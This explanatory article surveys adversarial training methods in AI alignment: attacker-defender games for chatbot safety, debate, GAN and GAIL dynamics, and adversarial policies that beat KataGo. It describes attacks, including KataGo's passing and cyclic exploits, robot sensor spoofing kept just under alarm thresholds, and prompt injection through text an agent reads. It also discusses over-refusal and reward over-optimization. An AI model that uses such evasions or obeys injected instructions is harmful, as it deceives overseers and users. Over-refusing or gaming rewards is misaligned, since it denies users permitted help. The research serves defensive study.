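# When adversarial training helps or hurts AI alignment

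## What makes a training method adversarial

Adversarial training is a family of machine-learning methods in which one component, the adversary, is rewarded for making another component fail. Some papers use the term only for training image classifiers on deliberately altered pictures. The broader sense also includes training chatbots against a model that writes hostile prompts, and training models to argue against each other in front of a judge. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, use all of these methods. Most of the goals behind them also have a non-adversarial formulation, which needs no adversary during training, and it is often unclear in advance which version will work better.

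### Two ways to pose one goal

The goal is a model that behaves well on inputs nobody listed. No developer can write down every request that users will send to a chatbot. The usual answer is to collect a sample and make the average error small. Write $h$ for the model, $x$ for an input, $y$ for the correct output and $\ell$ for the loss, a number that grows with the error. Training then looks for

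$$\min_h \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\ell(h(x),y)\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the data. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, credit many of machine learning's successes to this recipe. They also describe its weakness: someone can often break the resulting model by changing an input too slightly for a person to notice. An input that almost never turns up adds almost nothing to an average, however badly the model handles it.

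The adversarial version puts an opponent inside the formula. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, allow the opponent a set $S$ of changes to each input, for example shifting every pixel by no more than a fixed amount, and let it pick the most damaging one:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

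Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and $L$ is again a loss. The inner maximization is the attack, and the outer minimization is the training. This is a minimax problem, in which one player minimizes a quantity that the other maximizes. Mądry and colleagues trace the idea to the statistician Abraham Wald.

The opponent makes a guarantee possible. If the loss stays small even at the inner maximum, no change in $S$ fools the model. This guarantee covers only changes in $S$, and it holds only if the maximum was actually found. With a neural network, an attacker can usually only search for the maximum, and a failed search does not rule out a better attack. Robey and colleagues also note that worst-case training tends to lower accuracy on ordinary inputs, because it gives rare, extreme changes as much weight as common ones.

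### A game with four outcomes

Game theory supplies the rest of the vocabulary, and a small example covers most of it. An attacker writes prompts and a defender, the chatbot in training, replies. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, reward the defender for a reply without harmful content, and reward it again for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one. Each failure costs as much as the matching success earns. If every reward is one point, and "answers" means full compliance, the defender's totals are these:

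| | Defender refuses | Defender answers |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker sends a harmful request | +2 | −2 |
| Attacker sends a harmless request | 0 | +2 |

The attacker's score is the same number with the sign reversed. One player's gain equals the other's loss, which makes this a zero-sum game.

The defender's best strategy depends on what each player knows when choosing. If the defender must give the same reply to every request and the attacker knows which reply, the defender always refuses, because that guarantees 0 points while always answering risks −2. If the defender can instead tell harmful requests from harmless ones, it refuses the harmful ones, answers the harmless ones and earns 2 every time. In image robustness, as *A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games* (2020) points out, the attacker chooses after the classifier is fixed, whereas poker players commit without seeing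 each other's strategy.

If an attacker disguises harmful requests so well that the defender cannot tell them from harmless ones, the defender's best strategy is to refuse at random two thirds of the time. This earns it two thirds of a point on average, whether the request is harmful or harmless. The attacker can prevent the defender from averaging more by making one request in three harmful. These strategies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by changing only its own strategy. The defender's average of two thirds of a point is the value of the game.

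By contrast, a defender might learn from average traffic, where 95 in 100 requests are harmless, and again be unable to tell harmless requests from harmful ones. Always answering earns it an average of 1.8 points per request and always refusing earns 0.1, so it learns to answer everything. An attacker who sends only harmful requests then lowers its score to −2, which is 2⅔ points below the value of the game. That shortfall is the strategy's exploitability, which is how much a best-responding opponent gains beyond the value.

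Liu and colleagues prove that a defender at equilibrium gives a safe response to any prompt, where "safe" means a score of at least zero. The defender can always refuse, which never scores below zero. At equilibrium the attacker already sends the prompts on which the defender scores lowest, so the defender scores at least as well on every other prompt. They concede that exact equilibrium is hard to reach in practice. A score of at least zero can also still allow harmful responses. In the disguised game above, the defender at equilibrium complies with a third of the harmful requests, because refusing more of them would lose it too many points on the harmless ones. Raising the reward for avoiding harm from one point to five reduces that share to one in seven, but the defender then refuses six in seven harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. This is called over-refusal, and a defense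 that ignores it can look excellent.

The two players' rewards need not be exact opposites. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) argues that exactly opposite rewards make the attacker's job too easy. The attacker can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which neither helps with a harmless request nor properly deflects a harmful one. The paper instead rewards the attacker when the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one. This makes the game non-zero-sum, meaning that one player can lose without the other winning. The short proof above no longer applies, because the attacker is no longer trying to minimize the defender's score. *MAGIC* (2026), which also gives the players separate rewards, recovers the safety property by requiring a stricter equilibrium, in which the defender replies as well as possible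 to every prompt, not only the prompts it expects.

### How a language model learns from a score

Fine-tuning is further training of a model that has already learned to predict text from a very large collection. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates its purpose with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Before fine-tuning, a model supplies the name and then continues with fragments of web pages, while a fine-tuned model answers in two sentences and stops. In the simplest kind of fine-tuning, developers show the model good replies and adjust its parameters to make each successive word of those replies more probable.

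A reward model reads a prompt and a reply and returns a score. Developers usually train it on people's choices between two replies. The Bradley-Terry model, a common assumption, converts the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers the first reply. Equal scores give 50 percent, and a one-point lead gives about 73 percent. Lambert stresses that the score is only a proxy for what people want, and that optimizing it too heavily can raise the score without improving the replies. In an attacker-defender game, a reward model's scores often decide the outcome, so both players can exploit its mistakes.

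In reinforcement learning, the model produces replies, the reward model rates them, and an update makes the highly rated ones more likely. The model doesn't need correct replies to copy. Practitioners call the model being trained a policy, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action. They normally penalize it for drifting far from a reference copy, which keeps the text readable and limits over-optimization. Reinforcement learning suits games because a player needs only a score, which can depend on what another player just did.

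### What the adversary chooses

The most useful way to distinguish adversaries is by what they can choose. In robustness training and red teaming (deliberately searching for prompts that make a model misbehave), the adversary chooses inputs. The image attacker of Mądry and colleagues makes small changes to pixels, while the attacker of Paulus and colleagues rewrites a whole request. A separate check rejects any rewrite that changes the request's original meaning. Without it, the attacker could make a harmful request harmless and be rewarded when the model complied.

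In adversarial imitation the adversary picks the reward function. The learner sees an expert's behavior but never learns what reward the expert was pursuing. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, write one version of the problem as

$$\min_\pi \; \max_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \; \big( J_c(\pi) - J_c(\pi_E) \big)$$

where $\pi$ is the learner's policy, $\pi_E$ the expert's, $c$ a rule that puts a cost (a reward with its sign flipped) on each action in each situation, and $J_c$ the cost that a policy runs up on average under that rule. The adversary searches the set $\mathcal{C}$ for the cost that makes the learner look worst beside the expert. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, explain the appeal: a learner that does as well as the expert under every candidate reward must also do as well under the true one, so long as the true one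 is among the candidates. They call this adversary a discriminator, a model whose training teaches it to tell the expert's behavior from the learner's. The name comes from generative adversarial networks, where one network makes artificial data and another tries to spot it. *Train simultaneously, generalize better* (2020) treats those networks and robustness training alike as zero-sum games between a "min" and a "max" player.

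In debate, each agent is the other's adversary and chooses which arguments to make. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, propose that two agents answer a question and then take turns making short statements, after which a human judge names a winner. The proposal depends on the empirical claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

All of these adversaries work during training, and their successes change the model's parameters. Developers can also use an adversary only for testing, where they report its successes but leave the model unchanged. The same attacker can serve both purposes, as when Paulus and colleagues train one alongside a defender and then use it to test other models. The distinction is less clear when developers fine-tune a model on prompts collected from a red-teaming exercise, as in the common find-and-patch loop.

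If a model withstands the attacker it was trained against, that is only weak evidence of robustness, because the model learned from those same attacks. An adaptive attack, which is designed for the specific defense being tested, is a harder test, and it is equally fair for models trained without an adversary.

### Ways to do without the opponent

Sometimes the inner problem has an exact solution, and a formula can replace the adversary. Suppose the imitation objective allows only costs that are weighted sums of a few measured features of behavior, with a weight vector of length at most one. The worst such cost has a weight vector that points along the gap between the learner's average features and the expert's, so the maximum equals the length of the gap. If the averages differ by 3 on one feature and 4 on another, the maximum is 5, and finding it doesn't require training a discriminator.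 The learner then reduces that distance. Ho and Ermon point out that if no cost in the restricted set explains the expert's behavior, matching the expert's average features does not guarantee imitation.

Another option is to replace the worst case with something easier to compute, such as the average over random changes to the input. Robey and colleagues report that using this average leaves classifiers too fragile. As a compromise, they count an input as a failure only when more than a chosen fraction of the possible changes, such as one in a hundred, cause an error. A researcher can also compute a proven upper bound on the inner maximum and train the model to lower it. This bound may overestimate the danger, but only a bound can show that no permitted attack exists, because a search for attacks can miss the worst one.

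The remaining option is cooperative training, which keeps two agents but makes their rewards rise together. *The Alignment Waltz* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) pairs a conversation agent with a feedback agent that suggests revisions. The conversation agent scores 1 for a reply that is neither unsafe nor over-refusing, and 0 otherwise. The feedback agent's core reward is the change in that score, so it gets 1 for a suggestion that repairs a bad reply and -1 for one that spoils a good reply. Neither agent is rewarded for the other's failure. However, both rewards depend on the same judge, and the feedback agent gets extra reward for agreeing with it, so neither agent has an incentive to expose the judge's systematic errors.

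### Three tests

In an average-case problem, the target stays fixed. With two learners, each update to one changes the problem the other faces, so training may cycle instead of settling. *A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games* adds that a network taking one or a few small update steps cannot be expected to find its best response. Irving and colleagues hope that debate training will be stable, but they describe a bad case in which agents learn honesty, forget how to defend against dishonesty, and then lose once dishonest play reappears.

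To test whether an opponent can exploit the trained model, a researcher freezes the model and has a new opponent optimize against it. Passing the stability test does not show that the model is hard to exploit. Training can stabilize because the defender has become strong or because the attacker has stopped finding new attacks, and the two cases look much alike during training.

An adversary can miss failures that matter in use because it explores only the space its designers gave it. Mądry and colleagues work with small pixel changes and leave richer notions of similarity between images to later research. Paulus and colleagues restrict their attacker to natural language and leave other attacks to separate filters. Both choices are reasonable, but they limit which failures the adversary can find. A defender could withstand every attack in such a setup and still mishandle a kind of request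 that the attacker had no reason to write.

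## Why two-player training can cycle or settle on an exploitable solution

When two players train against each other, each step can appear to improve the position of the player taking it, while the combined steps can move both players away from the solution.

### A game that spirals outward

The simplest example gives each player a single number. One player chooses $x$ and tries to make $f(x,y)=xy$ small, and the other chooses $y$ and tries to make it large. The solution is $x=y=0$, where neither player can change the product alone. Suppose both players repeatedly take a gradient step, which moves each number in the direction that currently helps its owner. With step size $\eta$, the updates are

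$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta\, y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + \eta\, x_t$$

Squaring both and adding them makes the cross terms cancel, which leaves

$$x_{t+1}^2 + y_{t+1}^2 = (1+\eta^2)\,(x_t^2 + y_t^2)$$

With a step size of 0.1, the squared distance from the solution grows by a factor of 1.01 at every step, wherever the players start. After 100 steps, the distance itself has grown by a factor of about 1.64. Smaller steps slow this outward spiral, but the factor is above one for any step size.

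Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018) use this game as a simplified generative adversarial network in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*. They stress that the oscillation does not come from noise in the data. They also prove that if the players take turns, so that $y$ responds to the $x$ just chosen, the players stop drifting outward but circle the solution indefinitely without getting any closer to it.

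### Looking ahead, averaging and regularizing

The extragradient method adds a trial step. Both players move, compute their gradients at the trial point, return to their starting point, and use those gradients for the real step. Starting from $x=1$, $y=0$, the trial step leads to $x=1$, $y=0.1$. Since $y$ is positive there, the real step lowers $x$ to 0.99 while raising $y$ to 0.1. The squared distance from the origin falls from 1 to 0.9901.

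With step size $\eta$, each update multiplies the squared distance to the equilibrium by $1-\eta^2+\eta^4$, so 100 updates with step size 0.1 shrink the distance to about 0.61 of its original value. Each update requires two gradient computations. Gidel and colleagues describe a variant that needs only one because it reuses the gradient from the previous look-ahead.

Averaging takes the mean of all the points visited, without changing the updates. When the players take turns updating, the average approaches the solution because the mean of a loop lies near its center. When they update simultaneously, the loops keep growing and the average diverges too. Neural networks add another problem, because averaging their parameters is not the same as averaging their behavior.

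Regularization adds a penalty for large values, for example $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}x^2$ to the first player's loss and $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}y^2$ to the second's. With $\lambda$ and the step size both at 0.1, the squared distance again shrinks by a factor of 0.9901 per step. The match with extragradient is no coincidence. Written out, the extragradient update for $x$ is

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta\, y_t - \eta^2 x_t$$

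and the last term is a small pull toward zero, just like the penalty's.

But a penalty can also move the solution. The game $(x-1)(y-1)$ has its solution at $x=y=1$, and the same penalty shifts it to about $x=1.09$, $y=0.89$. Similarly, *C-GAIL* (Luo, Pearce and colleagues, 2024) proves that a bonus for varied actions in generative adversarial imitation learning prevents training from settling on an exact copy of the expert.

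### What the convergence proofs assume

The proofs of Gidel and colleagues require the game to be monotone. In a zero-sum game, this means roughly that each player's loss, as a function of its own parameters, is bowl-shaped or flat, with no separate valleys. Monotonicity and a condition on the allowed parameters together guarantee that an equilibrium exists. Neural network losses have many valleys, and an equilibrium in fixed parameters may not exist for them. The proofs therefore do not cover a pair of language models such as the attacker and defender of Paulus and colleagues.

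The guarantee for extragradient also depends on exact gradients, but neural network training estimates them from small random samples of data. *Reducing Noise in GAN Training with Variance Reduced Extragradient* (2019) gives a simple game in which extragradient converges with exact gradients but diverges geometrically with sampled ones. Mishchenko, Kovalev and colleagues describe a similar failure in *Revisiting Stochastic Extragradient* (2019), where an earlier sampled version fails on a game like $xy$ in which $x$ and $y$ can grow without limit. They fix it by changing how the method samples.

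These methods can still help where no theorem applies. On a standard set of small images, Gidel and colleagues improved two measures of image quality by 4 to 6 percent over a strong earlier method. Mishchenko and colleagues found that their version may need fewer passes over the data, but each step takes more computation, which reduces the gain.

### Stable and still exploitable

Even if training settles, the resulting strategy may be exploitable. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, let a win score 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, and let a player choose rock 40 percent of the time and paper and scissors 30 percent each. An opponent who always plays paper wins 40 percent of the games and loses 30 percent, for an average gain of 0.1 per game. The value of the game is zero, so the player's exploitability is 0.1. A player who mixes all three equally loses nothing on average to any opponent.

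The flawed player's score averages zero against both a copy of itself and the perfect mix, so its weakness shows up only against an opponent who favors paper.

In a more extreme case, neither player has discovered paper. With only rock and scissors available, rock never loses, so both players settle on it and neither gains by switching. They have reached an equilibrium of the smaller game and their training looks stable, but a newcomer who plays paper wins every game.

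Two-player training can therefore go wrong in three ways, which need different remedies. If the players never reach an equilibrium, as in the $xy$ game, a better update rule may help. If they reach one only among the strategies they are able to find, a better update rule won't reveal the missing strategies, and they need opponents who play differently. They may also reach a true equilibrium of a game that rewards the wrong thing. In the earlier game of disguised requests, the defender played perfectly and still complied with a third of the harmful requests. No opponent can expose that failure by scoring higher, because neither player can gain by changing strategy, so fixing it requires changing the rewards.

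### The Go programs that lost to bad players

The board game Go is a good test case because the aim is unambiguously to win. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned mainly by playing against itself, using the equivalent of more than 15,000 days of computing on a single graphics processor. It searches ahead before each move, and "visits" measure how much it searches. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) estimated that KataGo was already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits per move. There was also a theoretical reason to expect it to be robust, since idealized forms of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium.

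Wang and colleagues froze a copy of KataGo and trained a new program, the adversary, solely to beat it. The adversary started with random parameters. It could query KataGo's network but not read the network's parameters, and it used those queries to predict KataGo's replies when searching ahead. It first played early, weak versions of KataGo, then stronger ones as its win rate rose.

The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13 percent of KataGo's computing budget. The researchers then added a rule that stops KataGo from passing until passing can no longer affect the result. The same adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program.

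When they repeated the attack on the patched program, they found a quite different weakness. The second adversary got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captured all of it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture. Training this "cyclic" adversary took about 14 percent of the compute used to train KataGo.

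The cyclic adversary was a terrible Go player that lost to human amateurs. KataGo beat human professionals but lost to the adversary, so the wins formed a loop, as in rock-paper-scissors. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the adversary's strategy by studying its games and won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. The expert even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

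The attacker's win rate is a lower bound on exploitability, because a better attacker might win more often. Nobody can compute the exact exploitability for a game with around $10^{172}$ possible positions.

### Attempts to train the weakness away

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 percent of its self-play games from positions with a cyclic attack under way. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games against the updated program, even when KataGo searched very little. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, using about half the computing of its original training, and it recovered much of its strength with a slightly different version of the cyclic attack.

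Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defense on later versions of KataGo and tried two other defenses. One was iterated adversarial training, which ran for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo trained until it stopped improving against the latest attacker, and then the attacker trained against the new KataGo. About 18 percent of KataGo's training games were against the attacker, and the rest were self-play, to preserve its general skill. The other defense replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighborhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

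Wang and colleagues measured the first three win rates below, and Tseng and colleagues the others:

| Program under attack | Attacker | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, no defense | Cyclic adversary | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo 2022, no defense | Cyclic adversary | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo May 2023, trained on cyclic positions | Retrained cyclic adversary | 4,096 | 47% |
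| KataGo December 2023, same defense continued | Retrained cyclic adversary | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo May 2024, same defense with new positions | Retrained cyclic adversary | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ninth-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic adversary | 65,536 | 78% |

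These rates show that none of the defenses removed the weakness, but they can't be used to rank the defenses because the attackers had different amounts of training. Extra search helped, but not enough to rely on, and ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the later experiments, reports that the retrained adversary's win rate against the December 2023 program fell from 65 percent at 4,096 visits to 27 percent at 65,536.

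The December 2023 program also had a new weakness unrelated to rings. In the "gift attack", KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and then needed to capture one stone in return, but a rule against repeating earlier positions blocked that capture. The attacker won 91 percent of games against KataGo at 512 visits but did worse when KataGo searched more deeply.

The failure in the nine-round experiment looks much more like the rock-and-scissors case, in which players settle because nobody has found the winning reply, than like cycling. If training had been cycling, KataGo would have learned to beat the newest attacker and forgotten how to beat older ones. But with at least a little search, each version usually beat all the attackers that came before it. Tseng and colleagues credit this to training data that still included games from every earlier round.

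The attackers sometimes got stuck as well. Those from rounds five, six and eight did fairly poorly against the KataGo versions they had trained to beat, so a researcher who stopped after round eight could easily have reported a successful defense. The ninth attacker then beat all of those versions, even when they searched deeply.

It is less clear why KataGo failed to learn something so simple. Every attacker in the nine rounds used a ring, varying its size, its location and the stones inside it in ways that hardly matter to a human defender. The vision transformer also lost, so the problem is not limited to convolutional networks. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because training against an opponent that plays exactly as the program does encourages little exploration. They reached this explanation by elimination, without testing a strong program trained in another way, and they do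 not rule out a more general problem with deep learning.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that interleaves convolutional and transformer layers. On 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, this network had an "attack probability" of 24 percent, compared with 70 percent for a purely convolutional one. Both networks had learned from human games, so self-play cannot be the whole explanation for the weakness. The improvement is encouraging, but the 24 games came from the original cyclic adversary, and a new attacker might do better.

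The programs in these experiments are now old. KataGo's main training run began switching to transformer networks in August 2026, according to its update log. The same month, Ke Jie, a Go champion who lost to the program AlphaGo in 2017, said on a livestream that deliberately clumsy, confusing play could beat the best programs even with a nine-stone head start, according to 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). His remark fits the earlier findings, but it was about Go programs in general and was not a test of the new networks.

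### Patching one hole or closing a class

In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to beat them. Tseng and colleagues conclude that training against enough different attacks might eventually make a Go program fully robust, but that producing those attacks is the bottleneck. The defense did make some progress toward robustness. The separately trained attacker needed less than 5 percent as much computing as the defended program to beat it at 512 visits, but its win rate stalled at 4 percent when the program searched eight times as much. A defense that doesn't rule out attacks can still be worth having if it increases the computing they require.

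Patching has worked less well in robotics. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), some agents attack a humanoid robot's sensors and motor commands while others revise its defenses. After the defenders set limits on plausible movement, one attacker falsified the robot's progress at a rate just below the speed limit, and another kept a sensor error below the alarm threshold. Without a defense, 30 of 40 attack runs disrupted the robot's mission. When the researchers paired those 30 successful attacks with defenses, the robot reached its goal in only 11 of 90 runs. The defenses caused no failures when there was no attack, but the robot failed in 16 of the 30 runs that paired a defense with an attack that had been harmless on its own.

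Another approach is to train the program in a way that exposes it to a wider range of strategies without a researcher supplying them. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a population of different opponents, or using the regularized method behind DeepNash, a program that plays the board game Stratego. That method approximates a Nash equilibrium and works in Stratego, which is an even larger game than Go. They did not try either option on KataGo.

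Restricting what the program can do may block a whole class of attacks at once. The rule against early passing stopped the passing attack completely, and the next adversary never won that way. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports a similar pattern for language-model agents facing prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read. A detector trained on known malicious text remains vulnerable, because the attacker can see what gets past it and adapt. The most robust defenses in those tests instead restricted where the inputs to an agent's tools could come from. Such a rule could bar an email from supplying the account number for a payment, however innocent its wording. But a restriction only covers the class of attacks its designer had in mind, and the rule against early passing did not protect KataGo's rings.

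## Imitating an expert with and without a discriminator

The rules of Go supply a score. In imitation learning there is no score. The learner gets only recordings of an expert, which list the states the expert was in and the action it took in each. The simplest way to use them is behavioral cloning, which trains a policy to predict the expert's action in every recorded state:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\pi_E}\big[\log \pi(a\mid s)\big]$$

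Behavioral cloning is ordinary supervised learning on recordings of an expert, with a fixed target and no opponent. Its weakness is that the recordings contain only states the expert reached. A cloned driver that drifts toward the edge of the road has no example of steering back, because the expert never drifted. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) instead lets the learner act and trains a discriminator to tell its behavior from the expert's.

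### From an unknown reward to a matching problem

GAIL grew out of inverse reinforcement learning, which asks what reward the expert might have been pursuing. Ho and Ermon start from a version that looks for a cost under which the expert beats every other policy:

$$\max_{c}\;\Big(\min_{\pi}\; J_c(\pi)-H(\pi)\Big)-J_c(\pi_E)$$

As before, $J_c$ is a policy's average total cost. The entropy $H(\pi)$ measures how varied the policy's actions are. The inner minimization finds the best policy for a proposed cost function, and the outer maximization looks for a cost function that makes even this policy compare as poorly as possible with the expert. This is slow because each new cost function requires solving a complete reinforcement learning problem.

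Counting visits makes the problem easier to see. Let $\rho_\pi(s,a)$ be how often a policy reaches state $s$ and takes action $a$ there, with later visits counting for less. A policy's total cost is then the number of visits to each pair times the cost of that pair, so the learner's cost exceeds the expert's by

$$\sum_{s,a} c(s,a)\,\big(\rho_\pi(s,a)-\rho_E(s,a)\big)$$

Suppose that at a single decision the expert goes right 30 percent of the time and left otherwise, while the learner goes right 50 percent of the time. If going right has a cost of 10, the learner's average cost is 5 and the expert's is 3, a gap of 2. Raising the cost to 100 raises the gap to 20. With no limit on the costs, any mismatch in visit frequencies allows an arbitrarily large gap, and only a learner that matches the expert's frequencies exactly keeps the gap at zero.

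Ho and Ermon prove in general that inverse reinforcement learning with no limits on the cost function is the dual of a matching problem, which is to find the most varied policy that takes each action in each state as often as the expert does. The costs penalize departures from the expert's frequencies. Each set of frequencies belongs to exactly one policy, so a learner that solves the matching problem has copied the expert without needing to recover the reward first.

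Exact matching is a bad goal in practice, though. A few recordings cover a tiny fraction of the possible states and actions, and a learner that matched them exactly could never do anything the recordings happen to omit. Ho and Ermon therefore penalize extreme costs, which turns the strict constraint into a softer distance between the two patterns of visits. For one choice of penalty, a classifier can estimate that distance. The result is GAIL's minimax problem:

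$$\min_\pi\,\max_D\;\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\big[\log D(s,a)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\log(1-D(s,a))\big]-\lambda H(\pi)$$

$D(s,a)$ is the discriminator's estimated probability that a state-action pair came from the expert, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus for varied actions. Against a fixed policy, the best discriminator outputs $\rho_E/(\rho_E+\rho_\pi)$, where $\rho_E$ and $\rho_\pi$ measure how often the expert and the learner visit the pair. If the expert visits a pair three times as often as the learner, the output is 0.75.

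Training repeats three steps, which Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, set out as follows:

1. Run the current policy and record the states it reaches and the actions it takes.
2. Train the discriminator to separate these pairs from the expert's. Its log-odds then estimate $\log(\rho_E/\rho_\pi)$, the log of the ratio between expert and learner visits.
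3. Convert the estimate into a reward for each pair, and update the policy by reinforcement learning.

GAIL's usual reward is $-\log(1-D)$, where $D$ is the discriminator's output. A state-action pair with an output of 0.75 gets a reward of 1.39, and a pair that the expert and the policy visit equally often gets 0.69. If training succeeds completely, the discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere, so every action gets 0.69 and the reward no longer distinguishes good behavior from bad. A developer can then keep the policy but can't use the reward to train another one.

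### Three ways the game goes wrong

GAIL also does not stay at the point where the policy matches the expert exactly, because the entropy bonus still rewards the policy for varying its actions more than the expert does. Luo and colleagues write the training of the policy and the discriminator as differential equations and find that, at this point, the discriminator does not change but the policy drifts away. Removing the bonus by setting $\lambda$ to zero restores the equilibrium, but the bonus helps the policy explore and keeps it from overfitting to a few recordings.

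Their remedy, C-GAIL, comes from control theory, the study of how to steer a system toward a chosen state. One correction pulls the discriminator's output toward one half, and another cancels the policy's unwanted drift. In a simplified problem with one time step, they prove that training returns to the expert's policy from any starting point close enough to it. However, the policy's correction requires the probability that the expert would take each action, which is what the learner is trying to learn. The practical version therefore keeps only the discriminator's correction, a penalty of $\tfrac{k}{2}(D-\tfrac12)^2$.

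That penalty vanishes at $D=\tfrac12$, so it cannot cancel the drift that the proof identified. Any benefit must come from damping the oscillations on the way there. Luo and colleagues tested the penalty on the field's standard benchmark of simulated robots: a four-legged "Ant", a one-legged "Hopper", a two-legged "Walker2D", a running "HalfCheetah" and a reaching arm. With four demonstrations, the penalty made a strong GAIL variant converge five times faster on Hopper and cut its oscillations about tenfold on Ant. On all five robots, the states the learner visited were less than half as far from the expert's with the penalty as without it.

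In a separate comparison in the same paper, however, plain behavioral cloning scored higher than the original GAIL on four of five robots. C-GAIL closed most of that gap, and its results varied far less between runs. On Hopper, C-GAIL scored 2,636 with a standard deviation of 8, while cloning scored 2,830 with a standard deviation of 265. The expert scored 2,631, so C-GAIL was arguably the better imitator there, even though cloning collected more reward.

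The sign of the reward causes a different failure, in which the learner can come to prefer long or short episodes without learning anything about the expert. The reward $-\log(1-D)$ is always positive, so each additional step raises the total. A common alternative, $\log D$, is always negative, so each additional step lowers it. Suppose the discriminator has learned nothing and outputs one half everywhere. Without discounting, a robot that stays upright for 1,000 steps receives 693 points under the positive reward, while one that falls after 10 steps receives 7. Under the negative reward, the totals are $-693$ and $-7$, so the robot that falls scores higher.

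In 2021, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues measured how much this matters in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* On five of their ten tasks, episodes vary in length and better behavior usually makes them longer. The positive reward clearly beat the alternatives on these tasks until the researchers added an "absorbing state", an artificial state that the agent enters when an episode ends and that the discriminator scores like any other. Ending early then no longer just cut off the rewards, and the advantage disappeared, because much of what had looked like successful imitation was a general preference for prolonging the episode.

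The discriminator can also rely on differences that have nothing to do with the task, because it is trained to use any feature that separates learner from expert, and camera images contain many. Zolna, Reed and colleagues described this problem in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2019), where robots learned manipulation from video. Once the discriminator recognizes the expert by some irrelevant visual detail, the learner gets a low reward however well it does the task. They constrained the discriminator so that it could not tell the two apart on images from the start of an episode, before either had done anything relevant to the task.

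Orsini and colleagues usually got better results when the discriminator was given actions as well as states, but in a door-opening task with human demonstrations, a discriminator given only states worked better. They suspect that the imitator had to move at a different speed from the human, which made its actions easy to tell apart from the human's. Smaller discriminators also did better on the human data, so a weaker discriminator can sometimes train a better imitator.

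### Taking out the saddle point

A minimax solution is a saddle point, where one player is at a minimum and the other at a maximum. In imitation, this point is hard to reach partly because the reward goes out of date as soon as the policy changes. In the left-right example, the log-ratio reward is $\log(0.7/0.5)=0.34$ for going left and $\log(0.3/0.5)=-0.51$ for going right. A learner that fully optimizes this reward goes left every time. Retraining the discriminator then reverses the reward, because the learner now never goes right. Adversarial methods avoid this by changing the policy only a little before retraining the discriminator.

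Arenz and Neumann (2020), in *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods*, remove the need for small steps. They want to minimize the reverse Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch that heavily punishes a learner for doing things the expert never does. Instead of optimizing it directly, they hold the old policy fixed and maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\log\frac{\rho_E(s,a)}{\rho_{\text{old}}(s,a)}+\log \pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)-\log\pi(a\mid s)\Big]$$

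This expression never exceeds the true objective and equals it when the new policy is the same as the old one. Any new policy that increases the expression is therefore closer to the expert than the old one, however large the step. In the left-right example, the first two terms add up to $\log 0.7$ for left and $\log 0.3$ for right. The policy that maximizes the whole expression goes left exactly 70 percent of the time, so the learner reaches that policy in one update. Problems with many states need repeated updates, because changing the policy also changes which states the learner reaches.

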